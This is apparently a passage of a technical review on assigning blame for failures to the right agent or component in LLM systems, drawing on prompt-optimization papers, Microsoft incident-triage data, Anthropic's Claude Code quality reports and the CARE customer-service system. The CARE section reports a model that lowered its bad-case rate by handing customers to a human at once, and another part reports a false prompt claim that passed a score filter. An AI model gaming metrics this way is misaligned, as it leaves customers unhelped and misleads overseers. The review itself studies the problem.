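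The researchers therefore supplied false "correct" answers. They marked the next option on the list as correct for science questions, made up a random answer for logic puzzles, and added a random number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, learned from 30 questions of each kind, and then took tests with new questions. The false answers caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three tests, even when the software adopted every new prompt without checking it.

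The unchecked version of the experiment had 30 runs per condition, which gave it a 79 percent chance of detecting a large effect. The version that checked each prompt had only five runs per condition and a 12 percent chance of detecting an effect that large, so it could easily have missed some harm.

Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly produced general advice, such as to reason step by step or to answer briefly. Such advice doesn't depend on which answer was correct. In one case, false feedback helped. A model grading a logic puzzle gave feedback that all three characters told the truth, although one character's honesty was impossible to determine. The resulting prompt included the false claim that these puzzles always have definite answers, which raised the score because the model had been answering "unknown" too often.

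This experiment varied the answers but not which agent received the feedback. Advice to reason step by step might help the refund planner, the retriever or the writer, so it would matter little which one received it. The problem with the expired policy requires a more specific change to one particular agent.

### Edits that ignored the failure behind them

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. In most rounds, it picks an agent and draws one of that agent's failed tasks at random. A model reads the failure log and proposes an improvement, which a coding agent implements. If the failure guides the change, the new version should be more likely to pass that task than the other tasks its predecessor failed.

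*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) checked this in the system's public logs. Across 145 modifications, the new version passed the task that had prompted the change 8.3 percent of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6 percent of the time. The difference could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0 points), but the test would have had a 96 percent chance of detecting a ten-point advantage for the task that prompted the change.

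The system's design may explain the result. Its prompt asks for an improvement that isn't specific to the failed task, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal to let agents edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

The system still improved, and its best agent solved half of a set of real software problems. Keeping only the edits that raise the score can produce such a rise even if the average edit has no effect. Suppose each edit is equally likely to raise a score by 6 points or lower it by 6. A developer who keeps every edit will, on average, end up with the original score, but one who keeps only the edits that raise it will gain an average of 30 points after ten attempts, because about five will succeed.

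The real edits were similarly mixed, with a typical one repairing about 7 of 58 tasks and breaking about 6. When He simulated the system with edits whose average effect was zero, the best agent typically reached 51 percent, close to the 50 percent in the real run. Without selection, the best score was typically 24 percent in the simulation and 23 percent in the real run.

The simulation shows that selection is enough to explain the rise, but other causes may have contributed. The comparison between failures also cannot detect the benefit of an edit that helps with every failed task equally, since the chosen task would gain no advantage over the others. A refund developer who tries many edits and keeps the best could see steady progress even with a router that picks agents at random, and might conclude that the router works.

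### When the right feedback helps

In a controlled experiment, He showed Qwen3-4B, a small model, a failed question and its correct answer, then had it revise its own instructions for 180 reasoning questions. The revisions fixed the question shown in 52 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for other failed questions, so the feedback did guide the edits.

Yet the overall score fell. The average revision repaired about 10 questions and broke about 44, so the change was

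(10 − 44)/180 ≈ −19 percentage points.

More than half of the newly broken answers had problems with their form, such as exceeding the length limit. The model had often rewritten an instruction that kept its answers short and in the right format. A careless edit can therefore fix the fault that the feedback targeted but introduce new ones.

The result was better when the instructions contained planted bad rules. The average revision then corrected the answers to about 21 questions and made about 11 others wrong, and the score rose by 5.4 points.

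One planted rule told the agent to write numbers as words, so it answered "five" where the test expected "5." Twelve revisions started from failures caused by this rule. In six of them, the editing model blamed the agent for not following the rule, although the agent had followed it exactly. This misattributed blame within a single agent led two revisions to state the faulty rule more firmly, and none of the twelve fixed the problem.

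A second study kept the target failure the same and gave the editing model feedback showing either that failure or another of the same kind. Seeing the target failure raised the repair rate by 20.0 points for Qwen3-4B (95 percent confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the gain was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

Fixing a given failure didn't reliably improve scores on held-out questions, which weren't used to make or choose the edits. Qwen3-4B's held-out score rose by 2.2 to 4.4 points when its instructions contained a planted rule. Without one, the score fell slightly regardless of the feedback the editing model received.

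The second study also included an agent that answers questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs. Its shared code had planted bugs, such as reading only the first page of a customer's orders. When repairing a failure, any other failure of the same kind was about as useful as the failure itself, because both had the same cause. A failure of a different kind was much less useful.

When the researcher also restricted the edit to the faulty piece of code, the held-out score rose by 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 when the model could rewrite everything. These edits repaired 90 percent of the held-out failures that the bug had caused, but only 26 percent when the feedback came from a different kind of failure. The agent needed both the right feedback and the right place to apply it. However, the restriction required knowing where the bug was, and a developer with a real complaint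 usually doesn't know that.

### Comparing several runs of the same question

Software that has to find the target by itself can look for differences between runs. Zehle (2026), in *CANTANTE*, describes a method with four steps:

1. For each agent, the software writes several versions of the prompt. It then forms teams by taking one version for each agent.
2. Every team answers the same questions and receives a score for each.
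3. A language model reads the results in small groups, normally three runs of the same question. It gives every agent in every run a credit between −1 and +1.
4. The software averages the credits for each version of a prompt and uses the averages to develop the next versions.

Suppose three teams answer the question about the headphones and only the second gets it right. Its retriever found the current policy, while the other two found the old one, and all three writers repeated the page they received. The model should credit the second retriever and neither credit nor blame the writers. A single trace does not show that the old page has expired, but here the model can compare that page with the current policy from the second run. If all three retrievers had fetched the old page, comparing the runs would not have revealed the error.

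The method beat the better of two established prompt optimizers by 18.9 points on programming tasks and 12.5 points on school mathematics. It trailed by 2.3 points on questions that require several documents.

Position also had an effect in the mathematics team. Three agents with the same job solved each problem, and a fourth combined their answers. The first agent's credits were almost unrelated to the team's score. The relationship was stronger for the second agent and strongest for the third. Zehle suggests that the fourth agent gave more attention to the answers that came later in its prompt. If so, the third agent had more influence, and its credits would be fair. But the model that assigned the credits could have had the same bias. Shuffling the order of the answers separately for each model would help distinguish the two explanations.

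### Correcting one agent at a time

*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests possible targets by rerunning the failed task. The software adds a hint, based on the correct answer or the requirements the answer must meet, to the last agent's prompt. If the system now succeeds, the last agent becomes the target. Otherwise the software gives the hint to the agent before it, and continues back through the chain until a correction works or no agents are left.

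The software now has two outputs from the target agent for the same input, one with the hint and one without. A model compares them and describes how the prompt should change to produce the better output without a hint. It then groups similar corrections and writes one general correction for each group. The software tries the new prompt on the failures in that group and, if the prompt helps there, on a separate set of validation questions.

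Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for an agent whose correction is enough to fix the answer, which may not be the agent responsible. In the refund case, a writer with the hint "14 days" could give the right deadline even though the old page says 30. The software would stop there and never test the retriever. It would then try to explain how the writer could have got "14 days" from that page, and the easiest instruction to write is that the return period is always 14 days. Starting at the end of the chain saves computing time because the software can reuse the earlier agents' outputs, but it also makes the software more likely to pick the agent the customer already blames.

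Correcting one agent at a time resolved 186 of 244 failures in five sets of tasks, and giving hints to all the agents at once resolved only four more. Joint faults may still have been common, because an agent that has been given the answer can often make up for other agents' mistakes. In case B, for example, the retriever and the writer are both at fault, but a hint to the writer alone could resolve the failure.

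### Passing criticism back up the chain

*TextResNet* starts with criticism of the final answer and passes it backward. At each agent, a model separates criticism of the agent's own work from criticism of its input. If the fault is entirely the agent's own, the preceding agent receives a message that its output was fine. If the fault is entirely in the input, the agent's prompt stays unchanged. Each agent also adds its work to a shared record instead of overwriting what it received, so the model can identify which agent contributed what.

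Huang and colleagues use the results to decide which agent to edit next. The software counts the local criticisms that each agent has received since its last edit. An agent with n criticisms is chosen with probability

exp(n/τ) ÷ (the sum of exp(n/τ) over all agents),

where a smaller τ gives the counts more influence. Suppose τ is 1, and the retriever has three criticisms, the writer two and the planner one. The chances of being edited next are then about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the model had misrouted just one of the retriever's criticisms to the writer, the first two chances would be reversed. With counts this small, a single error can redirect the next edit.

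To test the routing, Huang and colleagues mixed up the first agent's outputs, so that later agents worked on material from unrelated questions. The model correctly traced the fault to the last agent's input in 96 percent of cases. But material about an unrelated question is easier to recognize as wrong than the expired refund policy, which looks like a good answer.

*NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) passes criticism back along a record of which outputs each part of the system used. At each part, a model writes a correction and sends any remaining criticism only to the parts that supplied that part's input. An agent that took no part in producing the answer therefore can't receive the blame.

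Their method also waits for evidence from more than one run. It ranks each correction by the share of relevant runs that support it, multiplied by the model's confidence that it will be useful again. If 6 of 20 runs support a correction and the confidence is 0.8, its score is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If only one run supported it, it would score 0.04. The software adopts the new instructions only if they pass a test on held-out questions.

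An occasional misrouted correction will therefore rank low, but if a router repeatedly sends critiques of the retriever to the writer, the same unsuitable correction will rise in the ranking.

### How much choosing a target adds

All four methods do more than choose a target, so their overall results can't show how much the choice contributes. The researchers also ran versions with and without target selection.

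| Method | Comparison | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CANTANTE* | Separate credits instead of a shared score, same number of steps | School mathematics | 13.4 |
| *CANTANTE* | The same, with equal computing budgets | School mathematics | 4.4 |
| *AgentGrad* | Hints used to find the target | Questions needing several documents | 1.4 |
| *AgentGrad* | Hints used to find the target | Tasks that protect private data | 3.8 |
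| *TextResNet* | Routing added after criticism is separated | Questions needing several documents | 1.0 |
| *TextResNet* | Routing added after criticism is separated | Programming | 0.2 |
| *NLPG* | Criticism assigned to particular parts | Following instructions | 3.3 |

Every experiment shows a gain, but most of the gains are small and uncertain. The *CANTANTE* figures come from a single run. The *AgentGrad* gains are less than twice the uncertainty in the difference, and the *NLPG* gain is five questions out of 150. *TextResNet* may benefit from routing more than the table suggests, because choosing which agent to edit next added another 8.5 points on questions that need several documents, and that choice depends on counting criticisms correctly.

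These tests compare choosing a target with not choosing one, so they don't measure the harm done by a wrong choice. Another result from Zehle comes closer to measuring it. When the model compared runs in pairs instead of groups of three, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 84.0 to 29.6 percent. Accuracy was 70.6 percent when every agent received the same score, so unreliable credit was much worse than no individual credit. The credits from pairs pointed in roughly the right direction on average but varied widely from question to question. This result also comes from a single run.

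*AgenTracer* tests whether a diagnosis helps a system on its next attempt. A small trained model reads a failed run and explains what went wrong, and the system uses the explanation when it tries again. After up to three rounds, performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2 percent across three multi-agent systems. CRITIC, an older feedback method, used the larger GPT-4.1 but lowered one system's accuracy by 5.5 percent by the third round.

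The explanations could be useful even when the model blamed the wrong agent. On Who&When, the trained model named the right agent in only about 64 percent of failures when it couldn't see the correct answer. But an explanation that the system had opened the wrong file, for example, might help whichever agent the model blamed. Researchers could isolate the effect of the agent's name by changing only the name in each explanation.

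### Why the experiments disagree

Whether the failures had a single cause that an edit could fix explains much of the disagreement. Melcer and colleagues started with very basic prompts, such as a request to answer the multiple-choice question. Asking a model to improve the prompt, without showing it any failures, raised scores in science and arithmetic. The prompts left plenty of room for general advice, and almost any feedback could elicit it.

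The shop agent's bugs were different, because only a specific change to a specific piece of code could fix them. The refund complaint is like these bugs, since general advice to the writer won't make the retriever fetch the current policy.

As with rewards, none of these experiments deliberately sent critiques to the wrong agent. The closest test, also by He, sent a correct criticism to the wrong part of one agent's instructions. The instructions had seven sections, one general and one for each kind of question. In one version, the editing model chose which section to change. In another, the software picked a random section other than the one for the failed question.

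Letting Qwen3-4B choose the section raised the held-out score by 2.7 points more than using a wrong section (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9). The benefit came from instructions with a planted rule. Without a planted rule, every method slightly lowered the score, so finding the right section helped little. Phi-4-mini showed no clear benefit from choosing the section.

Sending a correction to the wrong agent would probably do more damage than putting it in the wrong section of one model's instructions. A model that follows all seven sections may still use a correction that appears under the wrong heading. But the refund retriever doesn't receive the writer's instructions, so it can't use a correction placed there.

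The experiments also differ in whether they filter out bad edits. In *AgentGrad*, only 27 percent of the edits that helped with their own group of failures also raised the validation score. A system without that second check would have adopted the rest. In a longer test by He, Qwen3-4B made eight edits in a row and kept a new version only if the version's score on a separate set of questions didn't fall. With a planted rule, choosing a section to edit no longer helped, since the held-out score rose by 13.3 points that way and by 14.5 when the model rewrote everything. Similarly, *CANTANTE*'s advantage shrank from 13.4 to 4.4 points when the simpler method had the same computing budget and could take more steps.

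Choosing the right target therefore seems to save attempts when a system can make many edits and test each one. M3HF's weighting rule gives some similar protection for rewards. But the developer of a refund system may have only a few complaints and no large set of questions with known answers, so each wasted attempt matters more and a harmful edit is harder to detect.

A filter also needs correct answers. In the arithmetic test by Melcer and colleagues, false answers did no measurable harm when the software used them only to write prompts, but accuracy fell when it also used them to choose among the prompts. The result is exploratory, with five runs per condition, but it suggests that mistaken complaints are more dangerous when a developer uses them to approve edits as well as to suggest them. If customers wrongly insisted on a 60-day limit, a filter based on their complaints would reject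 the correct policy.

A bad repair can pass a filter even when the filter checks against correct answers. The prompt stating that every logic puzzle is solvable passed its test because the false statement raised the score. An instruction stating that the return period is always 14 days would also pass.

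## Misrouted complaints in working products

The experiments used failures that researchers had selected or planted, whereas a company has to deal with whatever its users report. Large companies were sending reports to the wrong place long before language models did any of the sorting, and their records show how often this happens even when engineers who know the system decide where each report goes.

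### Fault reports sent to the wrong team

Engineers call an unplanned fault or outage in an online service an incident. After monitoring software, an engineer or a customer reports one, someone chooses a team to deal with it, much as the feedback router chooses an agent. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that stops responding. The customer can't see whether the machine itself has failed or the cause is its network connection, its storage or a firewall setting.

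*An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) covers 20 Microsoft services, whose incidents involved more than 20,000 teams. Depending on the service, engineers had to reassign between 4.11 and 91.58 percent of incident reports at least once. The rate was below 10 percent for ten services and above 40 percent for five.

The same study reports that reassignment multiplied the time taken to reach the right team by 10.16 on average. Pham and colleagues repeat this as a tenfold increase in the time to mitigate an incident, meaning to get the service working again, but the original figure covers only the search for the right team. Even for that, it is doubtful. The services that reassigned the most reports had the smallest delays, and in all 20 services the reported multiple equals 1 divided by the reassignment rate, apart from rounding.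 Five of them show the pattern:

| Reassignment rate | 1 ÷ rate | Reported increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| 91.58% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 63.82% | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 41.87% | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 15.35% | 6.51 | 6.51 |
| 4.11% | 24.33 | 24.32 |

This would happen if the researchers compared reassigned reports with the average for all reports, and counted reports that went straight to the right team as taking no time. Suppose 4 of 100 reports go to the wrong team and each needs an hour to reach the right one. The average is 1 hour for those four and 0.04 hours for all 100, a ratio of 25. If each had needed ten hours, the ratio would still be 25. The tenfold delay therefore probably just reflects how often reports were reassigned, and it can't show how long a wrong assignment delays a repair.

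A second study by Chen and colleagues, *Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (2019), shows the work involved more directly. Across eight services, engineers reassigned 5.43 to 68.26 percent of incidents. In the worst service, they wrote an average of 11.32 discussion entries before assigning an incident correctly.

Neither study can show how quickly engineers would have dealt with those incidents if the right team had received them at once, because the misassigned ones may have been harder. Chen, He and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested six older automatic methods on ten services. The methods picked the right team for 32 to 71 percent of all reports but for only 17 to 52 percent of those that people had first sent to the wrong team. A complaint that people misroute is likely to be hard for software to route too, so a developer can't assume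 that a model will catch a person's routing errors.

### When people report the fault

Newer figures are lower. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's services for running generative AI models. Engineers reassigned 14.3 percent of the incidents reported by people and about 9 percent of those reported by monitoring software. One likely reason is that automatic reports often include the name of the failing service, while people describe the problem as they experienced it, as the refund customer did.

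"People" here includes Microsoft's own engineers. In the earlier data that Pham and colleagues collected on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, nearly a third of customer-reported incidents went to more than one team. This higher figure comes from reports more like those a feedback router receives, which are also from customers. The two studies cover different services and years, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that engineers write better reports.

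These rates don't measure misrouting exactly. Some reassignments aren't corrections, because a team may finish its part of an incident and pass the rest to another team. Other errors are never recorded, because a report is reassigned only if a team notices the mistake and sends it back. The refund writer has no way to send a complaint back. It receives the misrouted complaint as a new instruction, and no one records the error.

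The records also show that symptoms can mislead. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that worn-out processors could make a generative AI service produce gibberish, even though the model is the obvious suspect. Among serious incidents, 14.1 percent came from customers using the service incorrectly. In the wider set of incidents, 6.6 percent of the reports by people were false alarms. A router's list of agents would not cover hardware faults, customer errors or false alarms.

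Past assignments are imperfect training data for a router. Code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6 percent by changing code. Under time pressure, they more often undid a recent change, adjusted a setting or improvised. DeepTriage, an automatic triage system that has run in Azure since 2017, is trained on the name of the first team that mitigated each incident, which is sensible for a system meant to end outages quickly. A feedback router trained the same way could learn to send complaints to the writer because patching the writer usually stops them.

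### Language models that assign the reports

Several companies now use language models for this work, and their results vary with how much of the decision they leave to the model.

Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes a system in which each team has an AI agent that decides whether an incoming incident belongs to that team. If it doesn't, the agent returns the incident to the previous team, passes it to a team named in a troubleshooting guide, or leaves it for an engineer. By January 2025, six teams were using the system. The agents were right 90 percent of the time, and one team's time to mitigate fell by 38 percent. Accepting or rejecting one incident is easier than choosing among thousands of teams, so the 90 percent figure is little evidence of accuracy on the harder task. But unlike the refund system, this design lets the recipient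 of a misrouted report send it back.

For the harder task, *Triangle* describes agents with different roles that negotiate over where an incident should go. It reports accuracy of up to 97 percent and a reduction of up to 91 percent in the time before the right team engages with the incident. Typical services presumably did worse than these maximums. *Intelligent Triage*, which ran in Azure for more than six months, has a language model extract triage rules and uses those rules to assign incidents, so the receiving team can see the reason for each assignment. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, and teams mitigated incidents sooner.

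A system for Android app crashes leaves even less to the model. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes how ordinary software takes the top line of the app's own code from the crash record, looks up where that line is stored, and finds the team that owns it. A language model then analyzes the cause. About 85 percent of draft reports go to the right team on the first try. A draft takes about eight minutes, compared with roughly four hours by hand.

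If the lookup finds no match, the software abstains and flags the crash for a person instead of letting the language model guess a team. The share of false reports fell from about 30 to 8 percent, which the developers credit to structural decisions, including this one, rather than to a more capable model. The refund system could use a similar lookup. If the reply contains "30 days" and the trace shows the same words in a retrieved page, software can establish that the deadline came from that page before any model is called.

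A model without such help can do badly. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on two sets of 200 support tickets. The model chose the right destination for 26 to 33 percent of the tickets in one set and 36 to 41 percent in the other, depending on the run and the prompt. A simple program that looks only at word frequencies scored 50 and 88 percent. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better. But part of the gap may come from local knowledge, since such programs are usually trained on tickets an organization has already sorted. A general model can't determine from a ticket's wording alone which of two departments handles password problems. A developer who installs a feedback router should therefore describe what each agent does.

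### "Less intelligent": the Claude Code complaints

Choosing the right team to handle a complaint is difficult even when one company controls the whole product. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. No language model routed these complaints, so the case is not evidence of how often routers make mistakes, but a router would have had to do the same tracing.

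| Change | In effect, 2026 | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | The model thought for less time before it answered |
| Faulty removal of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Claude seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | The quality of its code fell |

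Anthropic had made each change for a reason. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The program was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper. A bug made it do this again at every later turn, so the model had less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The third change, meant to make a new model less wordy, limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more.

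Claude Code felt less intelligent to users because of a setting, the software that manages a conversation, and a line in the instructions, though their complaint sounds like one about the model. A router that could choose only among models could not have assigned the complaint correctly, and retraining the model would not have fixed any of the three faults.

The causes were hard to separate partly because of their timing. Two of them overlapped from March 26 to April 7. When Anthropic restored the higher effort setting, users whose sessions had triggered the bug still had a forgetful assistant for another three days, so anyone reading their complaints could have thought the repair had failed. Six days after the bug was gone, the instruction to be brief lowered quality again, and a reader could have thought the bug was back.

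The three changes also affected different groups of users, and together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a fault like that barely changes the overall complaint rate. Suppose users complain about 2 percent of sessions, and a bug doubles that rate among 5 percent of sessions. The overall rate rises from 2 to 2.1 percent. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

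The bug also prevented the software from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Users reported the faster usage as a separate problem. A router that sorted complaints by topic would have sent "it forgets things" and "my limit runs out too fast" to different places, although by Anthropic's account both came from the same few lines of code.

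Anthropic's own checks missed the faults for a while. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them, a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking, hid it in most sessions. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests also missed the bug, and finding its cause took more than a week. The instruction to be brief had gone through weeks of testing without any sign of harm. Staff found the problem only when they used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3 percent drop. This method, replay with one component changed, found a fault that general testing had missed.

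Anthropic credits the help of users who sent feedback from within the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. It also later had its models review the code change that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Complete information helps here for the same reason that full traces help a router find the agent at fault.

The company had a similar experience in August and September 2025, when three overlapping infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers for some users. Both accounts come from the company, which had the data to check its explanation but also an interest in how the events were presented. The 2026 account doesn't include how many complaints each change caused or which parts of the product staff suspected first.

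### A service agent that sorts its own failures

In CARE, a working product, a language model decides what caused each failure. Jiang and colleagues built it for the customer-service agent of a food-delivery platform that operates in seven regions. The agent handles missing items, cold food, late deliveries and refunds. Its developers wanted to replace the agent's model, GPT-5.4, with a smaller one of their own that would keep learning from its mistakes.

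An outside language model finds the failures by continuously examining conversations, not by relying on complaints, and an independent reviewer checks its findings. Neither sees a conversation's existing quality labels or which model served the customer. Signs of unhappiness, such as low satisfaction or repeated requests for a human, can make a conversation more suspicious but can't establish a fault by themselves.

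In one conversation, a customer in Saudi Arabia wanted a refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late. The agent never reported the status of the refund, and it displayed a card for an order from a different shop. The lookup tool had not identified an order, and in that case the written policy allowed the agent only to ask the customer to choose one. The card was a suggestion awaiting confirmation. After a 26-minute inspection, the reviewer classified the conversation as expected behavior. A router that treated every frustrated customer's complaint as evidence of a faulty agent would have tried to correct behavior that followed the policy.

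Once reviewers have confirmed a failure, the outside model looks for its cause among five possibilities, and each leads to a different repair:

| Cause | Evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It makes the same error again with the same context and working tools | A corrected example becomes training data |
| Written policy or prompt | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Its owners revise it |
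| Tool or surrounding software | Data arrive in the wrong form or go to the wrong place | Engineers repair the software |
| The judge or inspection | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Developers recalibrate the judge and discard the verdict |
| Infrastructure | A request times out, or a file is missing | Engineers restore the service, and the case gets no verdict |

Including the judge among the suspects allows for the possibility that nothing went wrong, which most of the benchmarks ignore.

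Where possible, the system replays the failed case, changing the model, the written policy and the tools one at a time. If that doesn't isolate the cause, the case is labeled as having several causes or an unknown one. In case B of the refund example, no single change would help, so either label would be much safer than a guess.

### Which failures the model learns from

Only failures attributed to the model become training data. If the earliest error came from a tool, the case goes to the tool's owners, even if the model also made mistakes later. Jiang and colleagues want to avoid teaching the model to work around broken parts. Such training might lead the refund writer to repeat "14 days" whatever page it receives. But excluding these cases leaves some real weaknesses uncorrected. Under CARE, the retriever in case A would be repaired, but the writer would never learn to check dates.

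Some cases are hard to classify. Another customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for a dessert order that the platform never confirmed. The agent looked up an order from a different shop, which a courier had delivered three days earlier, and reported that the order had no refund request. The customer said this was the wrong order. The agent acknowledged this, but the next card still showed the old order. The customer clicked to confirm it, and the conversation ended with a transfer to a human before anyone had checked the dessert order.

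The lookup tool contributed to the failure by returning the old order three times. But the customer had named the right shop, and the agent still went ahead with the wrong one. Reviewers confirmed the failure with high confidence, but the paper doesn't specify which cause the attribution step chose. Replaying the case with the tool returning the right order could show whether repairing the tool would be enough. Even if it were, the agent could still be partly to blame, because a more careful agent might have noticed the mismatch.

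Two further rules limit the harm if attribution wrongly blames the model. An independent verifier checks again whether the error was the model's own before accepting a correction, and the correction may use only facts the model had at the time. For example, suppose a tool reported only "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction can remove that claim but can't add an order status found later.

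The second rule would be valuable for the refund writer. The writer had only the expired page, so no permitted correction could contain "14 days." A misrouted complaint might still make the writer more hesitant, but it couldn't teach the writer to recite a deadline regardless of its source.

### What the falling failure rate shows

Jiang and colleagues trained a first version on past conversations and then ran five rounds of inspection, attribution and training. They tested every version on the same 559 simulated cases. They also compared each version's customer ratings with those of GPT-5.4, which was serving other customers at the same time.

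| Version | Confirmed bad cases | Simulated cases passed | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 6.42% | 93.00% | −4.57 |
| After round 1 | 4.35% | 93.12% | −8.02 |
| After round 2 | 4.72% | 94.58% | −4.87 |
| After round 3 | 4.47% | 95.30% | −3.13 |
| After round 4 | 4.11% | 95.17% | +0.34 |
| After round 5 | 1.97% | 94.10% | +1.73 |

Confirmed bad cases fell from about 36 to 11 of the 559, almost entirely in the first and last rounds. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 4.60 percent on the same test. These conversations were simulated, so complaints from real customers may not have fallen by two-thirds. Real customers gave the new model relatively worse ratings after the first round, when the bad cases had already dropped by a third. By the end, the two models were about level, with a lead of 1.73 points that could easily be due to chance.

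A model can also have a low rate of bad cases because it avoids the work. In one comparison, the researchers used the same corrections with another training method, which teaches a model to prefer the corrected reply to the faulty one. The resulting model handed customers to a human in its first reply. It passed only 15.1 percent of the simulated cases, but its rate of bad cases was 1.88 percent, slightly lower than that of the version the company adopted. The company avoided being misled only because it also measured whether customers' problems had been solved. The refund developer would need a similar measure to catch an evasive writer.

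None of the paper's comparisons test the attribution step. They compare ways of training on the same 280 corrections, which had already passed through attribution. No version of the system was trained on every confirmed failure regardless of its cause, or on failures assigned to causes at random. The gain therefore can't be credited to correct routing. It could be due as much to careful inspection, the quality of the corrections or the training method.

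Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't report how accurate the attribution was, and that attribution errors carry over into training. They also note that engineers changed the software around the model between versions, so the model alone may not explain the trend. Some of those changes may have been repairs prompted by the attribution step, which makes its contribution even harder to isolate. CARE also has one agent with several components, so even accurate attribution there wouldn't show how well a model can choose among separate planner, retriever and writer agents.

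*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose developers use automatic replays to produce a preliminary diagnosis of which part to change, while people define the correct labels and examine borderline cases. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a live product that answers questions about sports. Its factual accuracy had fallen from 88 to 75 percent in eight weeks as users began asking different kinds of questions, the databases changed, and the model's knowledge went out of date. A feedback engine now diagnoses failures and sends the findings either to the model that writes database queries or to the prompts and tools around it. The engine waits for several related failures before making a lasting change, which gives some protection against a single misrouted complaint.

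The evolved version scored 10.5 points higher for factual correctness and answered 41.3 percent faster than the original. These figures reflect the combined effect of every change between the two versions, so they also don't show whether or how much the routing helped.

CARE's developers could measure that value with what they already have by training two copies of the current model on the same number of corrections. One copy would train on failures attributed to the model, and the other on a random sample of all confirmed failures. If both did equally well on the 559 cases and with real customers, the attribution step would add little to the model's training, though it might still help engineers find broken tools.
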